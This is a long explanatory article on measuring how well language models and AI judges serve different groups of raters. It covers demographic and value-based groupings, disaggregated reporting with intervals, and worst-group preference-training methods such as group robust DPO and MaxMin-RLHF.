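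Human raters often agree too little on preference data for the test to be usable. Most of the preference datasets that Omar and colleagues tried, which covered images, video and speech, had human agreement below 0.2. Agreement was 0.28 on MultiPref, which compares text responses, and rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one rater. Such an increase counts as a pass, although it may mean that the judge is hiding real disagreement. A two-sided version fails judges that raise agreement too much, but with 300 items it passed judges exactly as accurate as the human raters only 52% of the time.

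### Why other tests found no gap

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, looked for group differences in three more datasets. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, label texts for irony, sarcasm or hate speech, and compared its labels with 1,000 human labels from each dataset. They report 21 tests of whether the model's error rate differed by rater traits such as gender, age or ethnicity, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. Their table lists 24 tests (eight ways of dividing the raters, each with three prompts), but the smallest p-value is 0.031, so the conclusion is the same.

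The same paper found large differences between groups on POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings of emails and Reddit comments. GPT-5.2, given ten rated examples, estimated how offensive people found the comments. Its error was 24.5 percentage points for people aged 50 and over, compared with 10.1 points for those aged 35 to 49 and 8.0 points for those aged 18 to 34.

One likely reason is that the age groups in POPQUORN gave clearly different ratings, while groups in the irony and sarcasm data labelled texts similarly. If groups mostly agree, a judge that gives one label per text is unlikely to fit one group much worse than another.

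The null results are also imprecise. In the sarcasm data, the error rate was 38% for Black raters and 28% for White raters, but only 117 labels came from Black raters. A simple 95% interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 19 points. The true gap would have to be about 18 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold.

The hate speech data show a third reason, which is that an error rate ignores the direction of the errors. There, one group of raters labelled 5% of tweets as hate speech and the other 21%, yet the model's error rates for the two groups were similar. Here is how that could happen with 100 tweets (the numbers for the judge are invented):

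| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets the group labels as hate speech | 5 | 21 |
| Tweets the judge labels as hate speech | 18 | 18 |
| Tweets that both label as hate speech | 3 | 11 |
| Labels on which they differ | 17 | 17 |
| Judge's error in the total | +13 | −3 |

The error rate is 17% for both groups, but the judge greatly overstates how much hate speech group A sees. The 24.5-point error on POPQUORN is an error in a group's average, so that measure would capture this kind of problem, while the 21 tests could not.

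These tests cover only gpt-oss-120b. The DICES results differed between judges, so an evaluator can't assume that the test findings apply to another judge.

### Asking a judge to answer as a member of a group

If a judge's ratings match a group's poorly, an evaluator might try telling the judge to answer as a member of that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested this with 23 open-weight models, which rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails on five-point scales. The study compared the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with each group's actual ratings. A change of 0.25 in its similarity score is equivalent to moving all of the probability by one point on the scale.

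With no profile in the prompt, the models generally matched White raters' ratings better than those of Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters' ratings better than those of raters with less education. They matched men's and women's ratings about equally well. Among models trained to follow instructions, as AI judges normally are, adding a profile made almost no difference on average, but the average combined slight gains for White raters, men and people with a college degree with losses for others. On offensiveness, similarity to the group's real ratings fell by 0.035 for both women and Asian raters, 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 is like moving 30% of the probability one point further from the group's real ratings.

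Larger models were no better at using the profiles. The same models without instruction training did improve for nearly every group, so instruction training may cause the problem.

Other studies also give little reason to rely on such prompts. When Mehrotra and colleagues added a profile to a plain prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's average error on offensiveness rose from 28.9 to 48.4 points. Adding ten rated examples instead lowered it to 5.3. Elle tried three ways of giving reward models a demographic profile. The effects were small, and most models fitted the groups better without a profile.

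### Comparing predicted differences with real ones

A better fit to one group doesn't prove that the judge has captured that group's view. Without a profile, the models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* rated emails as less polite than people did (0.38 versus 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). Nearly any profile raised their ratings, which improved the fit regardless of which group the profile described. Only five of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction as the group's actual difference from the average.

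Comparing two profiles removes this general push. If the judge rates a text 0.60 as a Black rater and 0.50 as a White rater, it predicts a difference of 0.10, which the evaluator can check against the difference between real Black and White raters. The study's averages for instruction-trained models give these differences:

| Task | Groups compared | Real difference | Predicted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
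| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness | Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.036 |
| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 |
| Politeness | Women minus men | −0.004 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy | Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.018 |
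| Intimacy | Women minus men | +0.029 | +0.014 |

The models predicted the direction of the difference correctly in six of nine cases, and two of their predictions were close to the real difference. They also predicted that women would find comments more offensive than men would, but the real ratings were almost the same. The real differences are small and have no published intervals, so some of the mismatches could be noise. Still, an evaluator couldn't use the table to tell in advance which predictions to trust. In a preference evaluation, the equivalent check compares the judge's predicted gap between two groups' win rates with the gap among real members of those groups on the same pairs.

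### Correcting a judge with human labels

An evaluator who has some verdicts from a group's members can use them to correct the judge's win rate for that group. Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 60% of a group's 2,000 comparisons. Members also judged a random 200 of these. In that sample, the judge preferred the new model 61% of the time and members preferred it 49% of the time. The judge's rate was 12 points too high, so the corrected win rate for the group is 48%. If the judge often disagrees with members, the corrected win rate is about as uncertain as one based on the 200 human verdicts alone.

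Mehrotra and colleagues tested a version of this correction on POPQUORN with 200 human labels in each trial. When GPT-5.2 estimated how offensive people aged 50 and over found the comments, its 95% interval contained the true figure in only 35% of trials without the correction and 90% with it. The correction also reduced the average error from 24.5 to 5.6 points, using only about 22 labels from that age group.

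They also tried directing more of the human labels to the groups the model seemed to fit worst. This gave the oldest group about 26 labels and reduced its error slightly further, to 5.2 points, but the average error across the three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. The correction therefore provided nearly all the benefit. An evaluator who already knows which groups to protect can reserve enough human labels for each.

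## Which groupings explain disagreement

Reserving labels for each group works only if the evaluator has chosen the right groups. Most evaluations compare people by age, gender, ethnicity or country, and critics object that these are the wrong groups. Women disagree with one another, as do people over 55, so a group's score may describe few of its members. Publishing that score may also encourage developers to treat a small average difference as something every member shares. If raters are actually divided over length, tone or tolerance for risk, an evaluator should group them by those preferences instead.

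One reply is that subgroup scores are meant to show whether a model serves some group worse, not to predict individuals. Grouping people by a trait can show this even when the trait predicts little about any one person.

### Judging styles in HUMAINE

Much of the recent evidence for the objection comes from a later analysis of HUMAINE by Prolific. By June 2026 the study covered 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and the US, and 50,769 votes, excluding ties. Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge.

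"How people judge" has a particular meaning here. Prolific sorted 48,864 decisive votes by how a rater's answers on HUMAINE's four narrower measures (task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics) related to the overall choice:

| Judging style | Share of votes | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweep | 42% | The measures favour the overall winner, with at most one tie |
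| Focus | 41% | Some measures favour the winner and the rest are ties |
| Flip | 17% | At least one measure favours the loser |

These families divide further into about 15 styles, such as votes that were based on communication alone. For the pairs of models that raters compared most often, a model's share of wins differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles, far more than between any demographic groups.

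However, Prolific infers the style from the vote itself, which can produce large swings even if all raters have the same tastes. Suppose model A has the better tone in 65% of the conversations where the responses differ only in tone, and is more accurate in 35% of those where they differ only in accuracy. If everyone picks the better response, A wins 65% of the votes based on tone and 35% of those based on accuracy, a 30-point swing without any disagreement between raters. Prolific acknowledges that the styles describe votes rather than predict them, and that they can't replace demographics in recruitment.

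The styles seem partly personal. Raters with at least two comparisons repeated a style 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. But knowing the rater hardly helped Prolific predict which model they would choose. Its predictions were right about 66% of the time, and giving an AI judge the rater's earlier reasoning changed their accuracy by about one percentage point. A rater's history was more useful for predicting whether they would pick a winner at all.

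In the detailed results, the 1% figure refers to how much raters write in optional comments. For judging styles, Prolific reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Both numbers are tiny, but neither measures how much demographics affect which model a rater picks.

### Why a weak predictor can matter for a group

Suppose two groups of equal size prefer a model in 53% and 47% of comparisons. The overall win rate is 50%, so the variance of a single vote is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group is 0.03 away from the average, which gives

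variance explained by group = 0.03² / 0.25 = 0.36%

Someone who knew a rater's group could guess their vote correctly 53% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. But with 2,000 independent votes from each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × 0.53 × 0.47 / 2000) ≈ 1.6 points

The 6-point gap is therefore nearly four standard errors, and chance would very rarely produce it. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

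| Win rates in the two groups | Variance explained | Correct guesses from group alone | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% and 49% | 0.04% | 51% | 1.3 |
| 53% and 47% | 0.36% | 53% | 3.8 |
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 55% | 6.4 |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 60% | 12.9 |

If group membership explained 1% of the variance in votes, one group could prefer a model 55% of the time while the other preferred its rival 55% of the time.

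Prolific explains a difference between countries in its own data the same way. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship, which tend to win on substance, rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while the reverse is true of Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT chat models, which tend to win on style. A gap of about 4 percentage points between two equal-sized groups is enough to shift nearly tied models this far, but it explains only 0.16% of the variance.

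The article gives no confidence intervals for these shifts. It has about 2,000 votes per model, perhaps 1,000 per country, so a 4-point gap for one model would be less than two standard errors. The better evidence is that several models with similar strengths moved in the same direction, though differences in topic could account for some of the movement.

### Predicting one person's ratings

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested directly whether a language model can learn to predict people's ratings from their demographics. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and chatbot safety, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the US. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text and one of the following:

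- nothing else
- the rater's age, gender, race and education
- an arbitrary ID number for the rater
- both the demographics and the ID number

Demographics slightly improved predictions on new texts rated by people in the training data, and ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID alone. Demographics made almost no difference for people who were not in the training data.

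To find out why, the researchers separated raters with a unique combination of traits from those with a common one. Demographics helped mainly with the unique raters. If only one rater is a Black man in his late thirties without a college education, those details identify him, and the model can learn his habits without learning anything about a group.

This is strong evidence against guessing an individual's ratings from demographics, but weaker evidence that groups don't differ. In the test on new people, the training data came from 86 people for safety and from 182 to 354 for three of the other tasks, which are small samples for learning how four traits relate to ratings. The sentiment task had 1,036 people, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* notes that the dataset's creators recruited only people over 50. The offensiveness ratings come from POPQUORN, where age groups gave clearly different ratings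 on average, so group averages can differ even in data where demographics barely help to predict a new person's ratings.

How much demographics explain also depends on the question. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) ran regressions on ten sets of subjective ratings. Facts about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance, including 2.9% for offensiveness in POPQUORN. In a survey about the 2012 American presidential election, facts about the respondents explained 72% of the variance in their votes, but those facts included political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics.

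These percentages should be judged against the most that any grouping of raters could explain, which is less than 100%. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional responses to news, the news item alone accounted for 13.1% of the variance in how strongly people reacted. Adding each rater's identity raised this to 31.7%, a gain of 18.6 points. A detailed set of facts about each rater achieved 15.5 of those points, though a detailed enough profile may also uniquely identify the rater.

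Some of the remaining variance comes from raters contradicting themselves, as the PRISM raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* did, and no grouping of raters can explain that part. Prolific has not yet asked the same people to judge the same comparisons twice, so it can't tell how much of HUMAINE's unexplained variation comes from this inconsistency.

### Grouping people by empathy

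Evaluators can also measure a psychological trait that might affect preferences more directly than age or country does. Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) did this in *Your Mileage May Vary*, using just over 1,300 comparisons of nine models' answers to personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you have financial problems yourself.

Raters also filled in an empathy questionnaire with separate scores for cognitive empathy (understanding other people's feelings) and affective empathy (sharing them). The researchers split raters at the median of each score, and of the two combined, then ranked the models within each half.

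Llama 3 70B came fifth overall but first or second in the high-empathy groups. Qwen1.5 110B came first or second in the low-empathy groups. Country seemed to matter even more, since Qwen1.5 110B's rank differed by up to seven places between the UK and the US.

The country result is very weak evidence, because the sample had 181 people from the UK and only 26 from the US. If everyone made a similar number of comparisons, the Americans made about 160. Wang and colleagues ranked the models by comparing each with the same reference model, which leaves about 20 American comparisons per model and an interval of about ±22 percentage points for each win rate. The empathy groups have about four times as many comparisons, so their intervals are about half as wide.

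Wang and colleagues suggest that empathy helps to explain the difference between countries. In their discussion, they treat British participants as the more empathetic group, but the Americans in their table scored higher on both kinds of empathy.

Still, the design has an advantage over HUMAINE's judging styles, because a rater's empathy score doesn't depend on which answers they prefer. Prolific is now contacting HUMAINE raters again for a similar study, which will measure their psychology, attitudes to AI and ways of making decisions. It has set a target in advance that the new measures must predict people's judgments better than demographics do.

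### Grouping people by their past ratings

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, built groups from ratings in a way that allows a real test of prediction:

1. A language model reads some of a rater's past ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language.
2. A second model learns to predict the rater's other ratings from that description.
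3. The researchers test the second model on people who took no part in its training. They write these people's descriptions from some of their ratings and predict the rest.

The tests covered six datasets, four of them large enough for confident comparisons. A rater's past ratings best predicted their other ratings. The written descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings, and demographics usually added little. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation predicted answers well.

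The researchers then picked a few descriptions and assigned each rater to the one that best fitted some of their ratings. On DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the useful information and predicted ratings better than country did. Roughly, one contained people who tolerate offensive language and the other people who react strongly to it. When the DICES raters were divided into four clusters, the proportion in each cluster was almost the same for every demographic group. On OpinionQA, the clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, even though the method used no demographic data.

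PRISM's clusters separated people who like simple answers from people who like comprehensive ones. This division would be useful for evaluating chatbots, but the researchers used only about 8,000 PRISM comparisons and treat the results as noisy.

Clusters based on behaviour also cut across demographics in another study. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) divides people into three clusters by how they label tweets. In the English data, with 174 men and 174 women, cluster membership had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Each test covered only one trait, so the tests could have missed associations with combinations of traits.

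Dividing people more finely doesn't always improve the result, even when every rater gets a group of their own. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM's raters back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each compared four unnamed models:

- an ordinary version of Llama
- a version trained with DPO on all PRISM raters' comparisons
- a version that also learned a separate profile for each rater
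- a version whose prompt described the rater

Participants preferred both DPO-trained versions to the other two, but the individual profiles brought only a marginal gain over training on everyone's comparisons together. It also made little difference whether the prompt listed a rater's demographics or summarised their preferences.

This may mean that PRISM's raters mostly want the same things from a chatbot. But the training method had only about six conversations per person to learn from, and some people's tastes may have changed in two years. Kirk, Liu and colleagues also point out that a model trained on everyone's data can learn preferences associated with certain kinds of prompt, so the shared model may already have adapted to some differences between people.

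### What each grouping requires

| Grouping | Data it needs | What it can miss | Can the evaluator fix it before seeing results? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographics | A short survey | Disagreement within each group | Yes |
| Combinations of demographics | The same survey and many more raters | Combinations with too few people to score | Yes, by listing the combinations in advance |
| Stated values or traits | A questionnaire | Preferences that people can't describe or don't act on | Yes, including the cut-off between groups |
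| Clusters based on ratings | Rater identities and several ratings from each person | Small groups whose members are spread across clusters | Yes, if separate ratings define the clusters |
| Conversation type | The prompts, or the instructions raters received | Differences between people who have similar conversations | Yes, if the type doesn't depend on the responses |

Groups defined by combinations of traits quickly become small. Homan and colleagues report that education affected safety ratings differently among Indigenous raters, but only ten raters were Indigenous. Another 44 of the 252 raters did not give their race or ethnicity, so any combination that includes race leaves them out.

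Using stated values to group people means evaluators don't have to infer from people's choices what they want. But in PRISM, people's survey answers only weakly matched the reasons they later gave for their choices. Evaluators who split people at the median should also keep the original scores, because the median changes with the sample.

Clusters need the most checking, because an algorithm will divide raters into groups even if no natural groups exist. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing whether the same clusters appear when the data are resampled, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they add anything to simple descriptors or a few earlier answers. If the evaluator names a cluster, such as "cautious users", people should confirm that the name fits.

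Scoring a model on the votes that defined the clusters would repeat the problem with HUMAINE's judging styles. The evaluator can avoid this by clustering raters by their comparisons of other models, then scoring the model under test on new comparisons.

Conversation type is the easiest grouping to obtain, and it may also explain some apparent differences in how people judge. In HUMAINE, people who chose a model despite trusting it less, or rejected one they trusted more, were often discussing health, law, relationships or religion. An evaluator who ignored the topic might wrongly attribute this pattern to the kind of people judging.

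### Explaining disagreement and checking for losses

The grouping that explains the most disagreement can be useless for finding a group that a model serves badly. In this invented example, half of raters like detailed answers and half like short ones. A religious minority makes up 5% of each half. The table shows how often each group prefers a new model to the old one:

| | Likes detailed answers | Likes short answers | All |
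| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religious majority | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Religious minority | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| All | 69% | 39% | 54% |

Length preference explains about 9% of the variance in votes, while religion explains only 0.8%. An evaluator who therefore split people by length preference would report win rates of 69% and 39% for the two halves. The evaluator couldn't tell from those figures that the religious minority's win rate is 20 points lower than the majority's, because each half contains the same share of the minority.

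Religion explains so little partly because the minority is small. If the two groups were equal in size, the same 20-point gap would explain about 4% of the variance. Like the micro average, variance explained barely reflects even a large loss if it affects few people.

Reporting scores only by religion would also hide a problem. The majority's acceptable-looking 55% includes many people who like short answers and mostly prefer the old model. A developer deciding whether to offer a shorter style needs the scores by taste, but the scores by religion are still necessary to check whether the new model is worse for a religious minority.

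Models can fit one group of raters consistently better than another even when facts about the raters explain little of the variance in ratings. Such facts explained less than 3% of the variance in POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. Yet across these two tasks and a third, the instruction-trained models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* fitted White raters better than Black raters by an average of 0.047. That gap is like moving 19% of the probability by one point on the rating scale.

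Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues also make a moral argument for grouping people by values. People don't choose where they are born, but they can reflect on their values and endorse them, so it may be fairer to represent someone by their values than by a category they never chose. This is a good reason for a chatbot to adapt to what a user says they want instead of guessing from the user's age or ethnicity. Evaluators still need to check whether the chatbot serves some demographic groups worse, since it can serve a person badly because of a trait they never chose. The same researchers say collecting demographics can still be important for measuring disparities between groups.

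## Reporting results and responding to a group's loss

Win rates by religion or age are useful only if readers know whom the groups represent, how many people took part and which model served as the baseline. Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for studies of how well models reflect different people's preferences. Under it, researchers would state what the model is supposed to do, whose judgements define success, how they sampled those people, and how they collected the judgements and responses. Researchers should also report sample sizes and uncertainty for subgroup results.

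### What to report

For a comparison of two chatbots, a sound report covers these points in order:

1. The target population, such as adults in one country who use chatbots, and how the evaluator recruited raters from it.
2. The groups, and confirmation that the evaluator fixed them before seeing any scores. Groupings added later belong in a separate section, marked as exploratory.
3. The number of raters and the number of comparisons in each group.
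4. The baseline, normally the model that people use now.
5. The micro and macro averages, plus an average weighted to the target population if the sample's shares differ from it.
6. The worst-group score, the name of that group, and the change for whichever group had the lowest score before.
7. The gaps between groups.
8. An interval for every figure above, including the averages and the gaps.
9. The mix of prompts in each group, and the scores when every group has the same mix.
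10. Any groups too small to score, and the rule that excluded them.

Developers should also disclose how many versions of the model they tried. Marchenko and Somov tested 36 alternative instructions for a model that detects toxic comments, and the best one raised the worst-group score by 1.9 percentage points. To see what chance alone would produce, they resampled the test comments many times and subtracted each instruction's measured gain. The largest gain left in each resample averaged 2.7 points, so the best of 36 instructions with no real effect would, on average, have appeared to gain more than the winning one did. A developer who trains several models and reports the one with the best worst-group score should make the same check.

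### From model cards to leaderboards

Reporting results by group, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation, predates chatbots. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached nearly 35% for darker-skinned women but stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men. A year later, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a model and give its performance for separate groups and combinations of groups. The system cards that developers now publish with new language models are longer documents based on the same idea.

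Reporting preferences by group requires information about the raters, which an ordinary test set doesn't contain. System cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2024 and 2025 include results on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about a group, but not whether the group's members like its responses. LMArena ranks models separately by prompt language and type of task, but it can't rank them by voters' age or religion without collecting that information. Prolific's HUMAINE does publish results by age, ethnicity and politics, but Prolific is not a model developer.

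Wu and Bodhwani found 29 research papers that stated both an aim and a human population clearly enough to classify. Together, these papers contained 38 types of evaluation, 14 of which tested subgroups. The count doesn't show whether the subgroups were large enough for reliable results. Because the survey covers research papers, neither it nor HUMAINE shows how often developers break down their own preference tests by rater group. A system card that did so would contain a table of win rates by group, with the number of raters in each. An overall win rate or a BBQ score can't replace that table.

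### A filled-in report

In this invented example, a developer compares a new model with the one its customers use now. The target population is all adult users in one country. Three religious groups, A, B and C, make up 70%, 20% and 10% of that population. The developer chose these groups before the test. Each of the 2,000 raters judged one pair of responses. The developer drew every group's prompts at random from the same pool, half neutral and half controversial.

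| | Comparisons | Preferred the new model | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 1,600 | 58% | 56% to 60% |
| Group B | 300 | 52% | 46% to 58% |
| Group C (worst-group score) | 100 | 44% | 34% to 54% |
| Micro average | 2,000 | 56.4% | 54.2% to 58.6% |
| Weighted to the population | 2,000 | 55.4% | 53.1% to 57.7% |
| Macro average | 2,000 | 51.3% | 47.5% to 55.2% |
| Gap between A and C | 1,700 | 14 points | 4 to 24 points |

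The new model wins overall on the micro and weighted averages, since both intervals are above 50%. The macro average doesn't show a win, because its interval includes 50%.

Group C may prefer the old model, but its result does not establish this. If its members had no preference between the models, a sample of 100 would still be at least this far from an even split about one time in four. There is stronger evidence that the new model is less popular in group C than in group A, since that difference is statistically significant even after correcting for the three possible pairs of groups. The developer can therefore report the difference between the groups, but not that group C prefers the old model.

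The developer should next collect more comparisons from group C. If the true win rate there is 44%, about 540 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss at the usual 5% significance level. At HUMAINE's rates of pay, that would cost roughly £1,700 before tax. If the true rate is 47%, the same test would take about 2,200 comparisons. The smaller loss is plausible, because the lowest of several scores is usually low partly by chance. The developer should therefore analyse the new comparisons separately from the first hundred. It should also fix the number of new comparisons in advance, since stopping as soon as a result becomes significant produces too many false alarms.

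### Groups too small to publish

Suppose the test also included 12 members of a fourth group, D, and seven of them preferred the new model. The 95% interval for their win rate runs from about 32% to 81%, which is too wide to tell us much about the group's preference. Publishing the result could also reveal individual answers. If all 12 had preferred the old model, anyone who knew that a particular member of D took part would know that person's answer.

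Leaving out the row for group D doesn't necessarily protect its members. If the developer reports that 1,135 of all 2,012 raters preferred the new model, a reader can subtract the 1,128 from groups A, B and C and learn that seven raters in group D preferred it. The developer can prevent this by calculating the published totals from only the three listed groups, or by rounding the overall result to a whole percentage.

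Merging group D with another group also protects its members but may hide a loss. Whatever the developer does, it should report that the group exists and that the model's performance for it is unknown. For example, PRISM had only three Sikh participants, so a developer using it should report that the model's performance for Sikhs is unknown.

### Group robust preference optimization

If new data confirm that group C prefers the old model, the developer can change the training. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to minimise the highest loss of any group instead of the average loss. The method's abbreviation, GRPO, usually refers to an unrelated reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization.

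Their method works as follows:

1. Each group starts with a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. The algorithm draws one comparison at random from all the data. The prompt includes the name of the rater's group.
3. It calculates the model's loss on that comparison and multiplies the group's weight by e^(η × loss × N/n). Here n is the number of comparisons from the group, N is the total, and η is a small step size.
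4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It updates the model on the comparison, with a step proportional to the group's new weight times N/n.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until training ends.

The factor N/n corrects for small groups' comparisons being drawn less often. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, and their average losses stay at 0.5 and 0.9. With η at 0.01, the second group's weight would rise to about 0.60 after 100 updates and 0.88 after 500. In practice, the second group's loss should fall as the model learns more from that group's comparisons, so its weight would rise more slowly.

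Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that attending only to the worst-served group may harm average performance. They therefore describe a version that minimises

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × highest group loss

Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives pure worst-group training. The developer also chooses how much each group counts in the average. Ramesh and colleagues left the choice of χ to future work.

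Because the prompt names the group, the model can learn to answer each group differently. If users don't reveal their group, worst-group training can be costly. In the job-screening example, the larger group (80% of comparisons) chose the efficiency response 90% of the time and the smaller group 10%. With the average weighted by the groups' shares, a model that can't tell the groups apart would reach these results:

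| χ | Predicted preference for efficiency | Larger group's loss | Smaller group's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 74% | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 0.375 or more | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the last row, training no longer pushes the model towards either response. The larger group loses the improvement it would have had. The smaller group avoids a model trained against its preference but doesn't get the fairness response it wanted. Collecting equal amounts of data from both groups would have the same effect, because the pooled preference would be exactly 50%.

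Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two groups. It reduced the worst group's loss most clearly when the groups had different preferences. When they differed only in size, the method did little better than weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. In some variants it overfitted the data.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Each country's most common answer counted as the preferred response, and a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected one. Over five training runs, the robust method gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy than the ordinary method, and it narrowed the differences between countries. The two countries it gave extra weight already had the lowest accuracy before preference training,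 so the method was correcting an existing weakness. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since the model chose letters in a multiple-choice survey and nobody judged its written responses.

### What MaxMin-RLHF proves

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that training with a single reward can't align a model with groups that want different things. They prove that the distance between the parameters of the shared reward and those of a group's own reward is at least

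ε(1 − s) / 4D

Here ε measures how far the group's preferences differ from the other groups', s is the group's share of the feedback, and D limits the size of the numbers that represent a response. The minimum distance grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. MixDPO has the same problem because Imai and colleagues still fit one reward to everyone.

The proof concerns a reward learned from pooled feedback, so it doesn't rule out a single model that pleases both groups. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the majority wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone, so a short, positive review satisfies both. By contrast, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates one group that prefers responses of 20 to 35 words and another that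 prefers 60 to 90. No response can fall in both ranges, so a model that gives everyone the same response will disappoint at least one group.

MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues' alternative, has two stages. The first learns a reward model for each group of raters. It assigns every rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The second stage trains one language model. At each step, it finds the group whose reward is lowest and updates the language model to raise that reward.

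The experiments with simulated users also tested MaxMin-RLHF. These are the win rates against the starting model, by the tastes of the group that was smaller in the unbalanced data:

| Dataset | One reward, groups 10 to 1 | One reward, equal groups | MaxMin-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Balancing the data recovered about half to four-fifths of the difference between the first and last columns, and the other group's win rate changed by less than a point on every dataset. MaxMin-RLHF then added 2 to 8 points, although each win rate has an interval of about ±14 points.

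MaxMin-RLHF also seems to have trained on data from equal numbers of users in each group, so the table doesn't show how well the method protects a group that supplies little data.

### Later comparisons

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested that case by repeating the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority close to parity with the majority only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Below that, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate for maximising it to help the minority, because MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward only from that group's comparisons.

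Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy resembles partial pooling. All groups share one layer of the reward model, which learns from everyone's comparisons which features of a response matter. Each group has its own small set of weights on those features. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF. The benefit depends on the groups caring about some of the same features. If only a minority cares about a feature, its members would still have to supply most of the evidence for it.

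*APPA* addresses a different weakness of worst-group training, which discards what the model could learn from the other groups' rewards at each step. The method keeps a running average of each group's alignment score, h, from 0 to 1, and weights the groups in proportion to e^((1 − h)/0.1). Groups with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would get weights of about 4%, 11% and 84%, so the best-served group still has some influence.

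On two sets of survey questions and three small models, this method raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with training on the plain average, though gains were typically smaller. In most settings, it also kept the overall score higher than pure worst-group training did. The plain average already gave every group equal weight, so unequal group sizes can't explain the gain. However, another model predicted each group's answers during both training and testing.

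### Giving groups different responses

All these methods are ways to find the best compromise when a group's preferences conflict with everyone else's. A developer may not need a compromise if the model can respond differently to different people. Suppose half of users like only response A and the other half like only response B. Any policy that treats everyone the same satisfies half of them on average, but a policy that is given each user's type can satisfy them all.

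Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compared the two approaches on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They defined overlapping groups by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home, and also scored everyone together. Each method learned from one simulated comparison per person, then chose coffees at random with the probabilities it had learned. The researchers used people's actual ratings to measure how well each group did, as a share of what the best single policy for that group would have achieved. In the worst-served group, this share was:

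| Method | Share of the group's best result |
| --- | --- |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 78% |
| The new algorithm, one policy for everyone | 80% |
| Picking a coffee at random | 89% |
| The new algorithm, with group membership | 93% |

Compared with random choice, both methods that learned one policy for everyone raised the average of people's own ratings but lowered it for several groups. The choice was among four coffees rather than chatbot responses. The researchers had seen some of the data before they picked the groups, and they deliberately included groups with unusual tastes, so the experiment doesn't show how common such losses are.

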